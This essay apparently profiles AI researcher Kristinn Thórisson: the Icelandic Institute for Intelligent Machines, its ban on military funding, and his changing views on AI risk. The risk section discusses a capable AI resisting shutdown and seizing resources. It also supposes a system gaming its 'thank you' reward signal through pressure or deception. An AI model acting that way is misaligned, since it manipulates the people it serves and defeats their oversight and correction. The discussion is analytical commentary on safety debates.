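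Thórisson made the case against deep networks in 2022, before these results. He could still answer that a high score doesn't show how a system represents causes, or whether it can go on learning for years. But the rise from under 1% to over 70% in eight months counts against his cartoon, at least for this kind of task.

A test of cumulative learning would have to change the task and later change it back, to see whether the system keeps the old skill. Eberding, Thórisson and three colleagues used this kind of test in 2021 to compare several learning systems on a much simpler problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart.

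## The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, public views on AI risk and present roles

Thórisson founded IIIM in 2009 to do the work between research and products. A university laboratory such as CADIA can try out an architecture like AERA, but it can't easily promise a company a working product by a certain date. Thórisson explained in *The Rise Of The Machines* (The Reykjavík Grapevine, 2016) that teaching comes first at a university, which limits the deadlines its researchers can accept. As IIIM's director, he has also argued publicly about AI, at first mainly about military funding and more recently about dependence on American technology companies.

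### How the institute works

In a 2010 interview with the Icelandic engineering magazine Verktaekni, soon after the institute was founded, Thórisson said that other fields in Iceland, such as medicine, had something similar to it, but computer science did not. He said that turning a research idea into a product takes considerable work, which often neither the university nor the company is well placed to do. In *Master and Servant*, a 2015 magazine interview by Allan, he said that academics may need a year or more just to publish a result, while a company needs something that works within two or three years.

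IIIM is a self-governing foundation with close ties to Reykjavik University's School of Computer Science. Thórisson's two models for it were the MIT Media Lab and DFKI, the German research centre for AI, which was advising him. DFKI had about 400 staff, while IIIM had five, two of them part-time.

Thórisson planned to fund the institute through companies that would subscribe for a fixed period without telling it what to study. In return, they could use everything it produced, regardless of who had paid for the work. He called the model unique and untried. He wanted six to twelve subscribers within ten years, each about the size of the prosthetics maker Össur. The main industrial partner at the start was CCP, developer of the computer game *Eve Online*.

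The plan seems to have changed early. A blogger who had lunch with Thórisson in February 2012 wrote in *Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines* (2012) that a sponsor could "outsource" a project to the institute, which would assemble a team and run it. In The Reykjavík Grapevine's *NOT SCARY* (2015), Thórisson said that IIIM did very little basic research and left it to the universities. Contract work is easier to sell, since a company knows what it will get. But it leaves out the most original part of the 2010 plan, in which companies would have paid for research they did not direct.

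According to Allan, the institute had received ISK 400 million (about $3.1 million) in public funding from Rannís, the Icelandic Centre for Research. This was about half of what similar institutes abroad received. Rannís supported AI and simulation as one of three centre-of-excellence programmes between 2009 and 2015. Thórisson wanted IIIM to support itself eventually.

CADIA and IIIM share many people. IIIM lists five directors: a technology lawyer as chairman, a biotechnology executive, a software executive, Hannes Vilhjálmsson of CADIA, and Thórisson himself. Yngvi Björnsson sits on the advisory board, as do a co-founder of DFKI and a professor from the Media Lab. Eric Nivel, the main designer of AERA, was IIIM's director of industry liaisons for a time, and two other AERA researchers, Jeff Thompson and Arash Sheikhlar, joined its staff. Much of the exchange between university and industry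 could happen without formal transfer because the same people had worked on both sides.

### Prostheses, police software and video

With Össur, IIIM worked on machine learning that helps a prosthesis adapt to its user. People move differently, so a device with fixed settings suits some wearers better than others. For the National Commissioner of the Icelandic Police, IIIM developed software for the mobile devices that officers carry on patrol. Thórisson told Allan that these projects had already proved successful, though he gave no figures. By 2016 the institute was also building prototypes and conducting feasibility studies for several smaller companies, including Mint Solutions and Svarmi.

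A later project, Ethosight, connects more directly with his research. Built by Cisco, IIIM and other partners, it interprets live video and can recognise situations such as a child playing near a hot stove. It applies reasoning to the output of neural networks and can refine its interpretation the longer it watches, whereas conventional software analyses each frame only once. A better description of one scene falls far short of what Thórisson means by cumulative learning, though an announcement in *All posts by Kristinn Thorisson* describes Ethosight as possibly the first system to demonstrate it. The project shows that IIIM was willing to build on trained networks, whatever its director thought of them as a route to general intelligence.

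### The ethics policy

In the 2010 interview Thórisson said it was hard for him to work in AI without thinking about ethics almost every day. He suggested that Icelandic researchers could set themselves apart by refusing money for research aimed at making weapons. On 31 August 2015 IIIM turned this into a formal policy, with the support of its whole staff and board. The current text, IIIM's *A Civilian A.I. Policy*, dates from April 2025 and sets these rules:

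- IIIM does not take on work intended to injure people or cause them severe distress, to invade their privacy or violate their human rights, to break the law, or to commit or prepare for violence or war. It also stays out of any project where there is reasonable evidence of such a purpose.
- It accepts no military funding, which it defines as money explicitly meant to further a military agenda or to prepare for war.
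- It does not collaborate with organisations that military authorities control, or that military funds explicitly sponsor even in part.
- A civilian institution that has done some military-funded work can still be a partner if such work made up less than 15% of its projects over the past five years. IIIM calls this the "5-15 rule".

The last rule is milder than the publicity suggested. IIIM's press release (2015) announced a stance against any organisation "even partially funded by military in the last five years", and Robohub's *Icelandic research institute unveils ethical robotics policy* (2015) repeated this. Under the rule itself, a university with military funding in one project out of ten would qualify. The exception is sensible, since a total ban would probably exclude many large technical universities. The text is less clear about a company that sells ordinary products to armed forces,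 because a sale is not obviously sponsorship.

The main reason for the policy is an imbalance in funding. The older wording of IIIM's *Ethics Policy* says that military sources paid for a large portion of the world's most advanced AI research, which could feed an arms race. The 2025 version acknowledges that civilian applied research has grown greatly but keeps the same rules. Thórisson gave Allan a plainer reason: "why should we spend money on technologies whose main purpose is to kill?" IIIM's other main worry is that governments will use AI to spy on law-abiding citizens.

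A critic could answer that armies also deter attacks, and that Iceland can have such a policy partly because its NATO allies have armies. This argument has won more support in Europe since Russia invaded Ukraine. Many German universities and institutes have adopted "civil clauses", voluntary commitments to work only for peaceful purposes. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) reports that the European Commission and some governments now question whether these clauses are useful.

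IIIM said in 2015 that its policy was the first of its kind, and it still says so in the current text, "as far as we know". But IIIM also praises Japan for having kept military research out of its universities for more than half a century, so IIIM was at most the first AI institute with such a policy.

The harder problem is that the policy covers only IIIM's own projects and partners. Anyone can read a published paper, and a method for recognising a child near a stove may also help a soldier detect a person near a fence. In its August 2015 newsletter, IIIM (2015) reasonably wrote that creating intelligent machines is not unethical and that "what matters is how they are used", but it has little say in how people use its results once they are public.

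Thórisson's partial remedy, which he described to Muehlhauser in 2014, is a licence condition he wrote called the CADIA Clause. It forbids people to use the licensed software to invade privacy, violate human rights, cause bodily or emotional distress, or commit or prepare for war. Anyone can add the clause to an existing licence, and his group releases its AERA software under it. The clause gives the code's owner grounds to object to misuse, but it does not protect the ideas, so a weapons laboratory could read the papers and write its own version.

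In the same interview, Thórisson supported disclosing publicly funded results because a small group that keeps knowledge to itself can more easily use it against everyone else. This openness may also allow some military use.

### Views on AI risk from 2010 to 2020

Thórisson's most consistent fear is how people will use powerful machines. In 2010 he told Verktaekni that the greatest threat came from combining strong technology with politics, power struggles and greed. His example was telephone surveillance. Nobody has time to listen to everyone's calls, but a machine could monitor all of them and raise an alert whenever someone mentioned a chosen subject. He expected this to be possible within 20 years, and speech recognition became good enough well before then.

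He has been much less worried about machines escaping human control. In 2012 he and John Laird, another researcher on cognitive architectures, answered a questionnaire from the blogger Alexander Kruel about the risks of AI, including the risk to human existence. IIIM's *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* presented their answers as reassuring.

Thórisson gave his fullest argument in the 2014 interview with Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser was working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI safe, and he asked whether designers should build AGI for safety from the ground up, as they do with autopilot software. Thórisson first argued that a ban on dangerous research would have to hold in every country, and that people are bad at predicting which research will turn out to be useful. He preferred to regulate applications through permits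 and inspections, as governments do with explosives and uranium. He compared the AI of the time to firearms and power tools and considered it less dangerous than nuclear power or genetic engineering, but added that this might change radically in the coming decades.

Regulating applications works best when the danger begins with the application. If an AI system could cause serious harm during training or testing, a permit for the finished product would come too late.

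Muehlhauser also asked about the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that superhuman AI might be the greatest threat humanity has faced. As Thórisson summarised the argument, such a system must generate its own subgoals, its designers can't control which ones it generates, and so they can't ensure that it behaves safely. He called this a reasonable conclusion from incorrect premises. People were imagining a very powerful version of present software, which is unpredictable for two reasons:

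- Programmers make mistakes, and many of these show up only when a particular state of the program meets a particular situation. There are far too many combinations to test.
- The program has no understanding of how it achieves its goals, so it can't examine its own methods or improve them.

He argued that a system like AERA would avoid much of this because it builds its own knowledge, models its own operation and works toward top-level goals people give it. Its designers could also "open the hood" and read its logic. He expected future superhuman software to be more like "an autonomous hammer" than a mad dictator. He said that the research was only half done and that nobody knew whether AERA could reach even human-level intelligence.

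Muehlhauser replied that Hawking was probably worried about something else, an argument that comes from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that argument, a machine that is neither faulty nor deranged may pursue its goal very competently, but the goal may differ slightly from what people want, and almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Muehlhauser asked whether Thórisson's points undercut that argument too. Thórisson answered, "Yes, absolutely," and the interview ended there.

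Thórisson's arguments, as they stand, do not undercut the concern about AI risk. AERA's agent S1 treated an interviewer's "thank you" as a sign of success, which was harmless in a system that could only talk and move cubes. A far more capable system with the same goal might get more thanks through pressure or deception than through good answers. Fixed top-level goals would make the problem worse, because the system would reliably keep pursuing the wrong target. Thórisson's better point is that people could inspect the system's plans and notice the deception. It is not known whether they could still do so with millions of interacting models, and AERA has been far too small to test this.

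In August 2015 he returned to the subject on Icelandic radio. He said a machine would need general intelligence to threaten society, and that this was at least two decades away. IIIM wrote that he considered claims of its imminent arrival "greatly exaggerated". The press list on his Reykjavik University page says another broadcast that month covered the "scare tactics" of Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Bostrom. He told Allan that no mainstream laboratory had any idea how to make a machine autonomous enough to decide one day that it liked yo-yos. He also linked the fear of a takeover to machines with a will and real experiences, and said even a first idea for such machines was at least 50 years away. But a chess program tries to win without experiencing anything, and a more capable program could likewise pursue a harmful goal without being conscious.

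He estimated that general intelligence would arrive no earlier than 2035. The progress of trained networks since 2015 makes an earlier arrival look much more likely than it did then.

*Safe Baby AGI*, written that year by Jordi Bieger, Thórisson and Pei Wang, argued that nobody can prove in advance the safety of a machine that keeps learning, because its behaviour depends partly on what happens to it. The machine would, however, start out about as harmless as a baby, and the best hope was to educate it well. This approach suits a system that grows from a small seed better than it suits large neural networks, which already have considerable abilities when they finish training. *Error-Correction for AI Safety* (2020), which Thórisson wrote with Nadisha-Marie Aliman and others, likewise preferred correction to prohibition.

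In the 2016 Grapevine interview he gave the example of a self-driving car that has learned what a stop sign looks like and then encounters one with bullet holes in it. An ordinary trained system may mistake it for something else, and its makers can't foresee every such variation. He wanted a machine that would judge how reliable its knowledge was, recognise that it could not identify the sign, and choose the safest manoeuvre. Such a machine, he said, "will become safer and safer over time". The example supports his view on accidents caused by ignorance, but it has little bearing on the danger Muehlhauser raised, of a machine that understands its situation well and pursues the wrong goal.

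### The American "Manhattan Project" and Nordic AI

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. In *Laughable Madness*, Thórisson argued that the programme would fail. He wrote that the physicists who built the atomic bomb had a tested theory of matter and energy, but that nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. He compared the plan to funding alchemists in the 1100s and argued that more money would bring only a "linear and disappointing continuation" of existing AI.

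He thought the attempt would still do damage. Other countries would join the race, and the resulting unreliable technology would be used in weapons. Weapons don't have to be as dependable as systems for hospitals or bridges, because an aggressor can tolerate some mistaken killings.

*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) opposed the same recommendation and called an AGI race "a suicide race". Tegmark's objection is strongest if the project might succeed, while Thórisson was confident that it could not. Evidence of rapid progress therefore strengthens Tegmark's case and weakens Thórisson's.

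The analogy with alchemy is also open to dispute. Engineers built useful steam engines a century before physicists explained them, so the lack of a theory doesn't show that a method has reached its limit. Thórisson supported his case with a 2024 study in which GPT-4 failed at tic-tac-toe. Two years later, trained networks were solving most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, progress that is hard to call disappointing. He may still be right that nobody understands intelligence well, but the lack of a theory has held back progress much less than he expected.

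In March 2025, WASP's *National academic AI centers in the Nordics formalize collaboration* reported an agreement between AI research centres in Sweden, Finland, Denmark, Norway and Iceland, with CADIA as the Icelandic partner. Thórisson commented that work over the next 50 years would bring thinking machines into every corner of society, and that the Nordic countries should design their own AI rather than let others decide its nature.

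Thórisson went further in May 2026, when he introduced the report *Better Machine Intelligence* by claiming that contemporary AI threatens democracy, freedom and the sovereignty of the Nordic countries (Thórisson, 2026, *New IIIM Report*). He sees the problem as its opacity, which makes it hard to govern. He wants small countries to move as far away from it as possible, toward transparent systems that can learn from little data.

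His emphasis has changed since 2015, when he called AI a power tool and remarked that nobody feared power tools taking over the world. By 2026 he saw the AI already in use as a threat to society. He already had the underlying worry in the 2015 Grapevine interview, where his biggest concern was that a small elite might control everyone else through privileged access to powerful technology. He now thinks existing systems are enough to make this a present danger.

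The case for Nordic independence is strong where a government or hospital would otherwise depend on a foreign company whose system it can't inspect. The proposed alternative is much less certain. Thórisson says that transparent technologies already exist in research labs, but AERA, the one he knows best, has been demonstrated only on small tasks. A country that gave up the leading models for such systems might lose a lot of useful capability and still have to buy it from abroad later.

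He also writes that current AI can't yet take the jobs of a large part of the population, because most tasks require more than statistical information. This does not follow, since a network that learns from statistics may still acquire methods that work on new problems. The only way to find out which jobs it can do is therefore to test it on them.

### Present roles

Thórisson is a professor of computer science at Reykjavik University and the managing director of IIIM, whose staff page still listed him in that post in February 2026. Sources disagree about his position at CADIA. Muehlhauser called him its former co-director in 2014, WASP called him its director in March 2025, and IIIM names Björnsson as the current director.

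In August 2025 Reykjavik University hosted the eighteenth annual AGI Conference, run by the AGI Society, which Thórisson co-founded and Ben Goertzel chairs. The keynote speakers included Thórisson, his co-author Henry Minsky, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

Thórisson also sits on the editorial board of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. He is editor-in-chief of the Springer Nature journal *AI Perspectives & Advances*, whose editorial board includes Nivel, Helgason, Steunebrink, Wang, Minsky and Hugo Latapie of Cisco, all of whom have worked with him on AERA or co-written papers with him.
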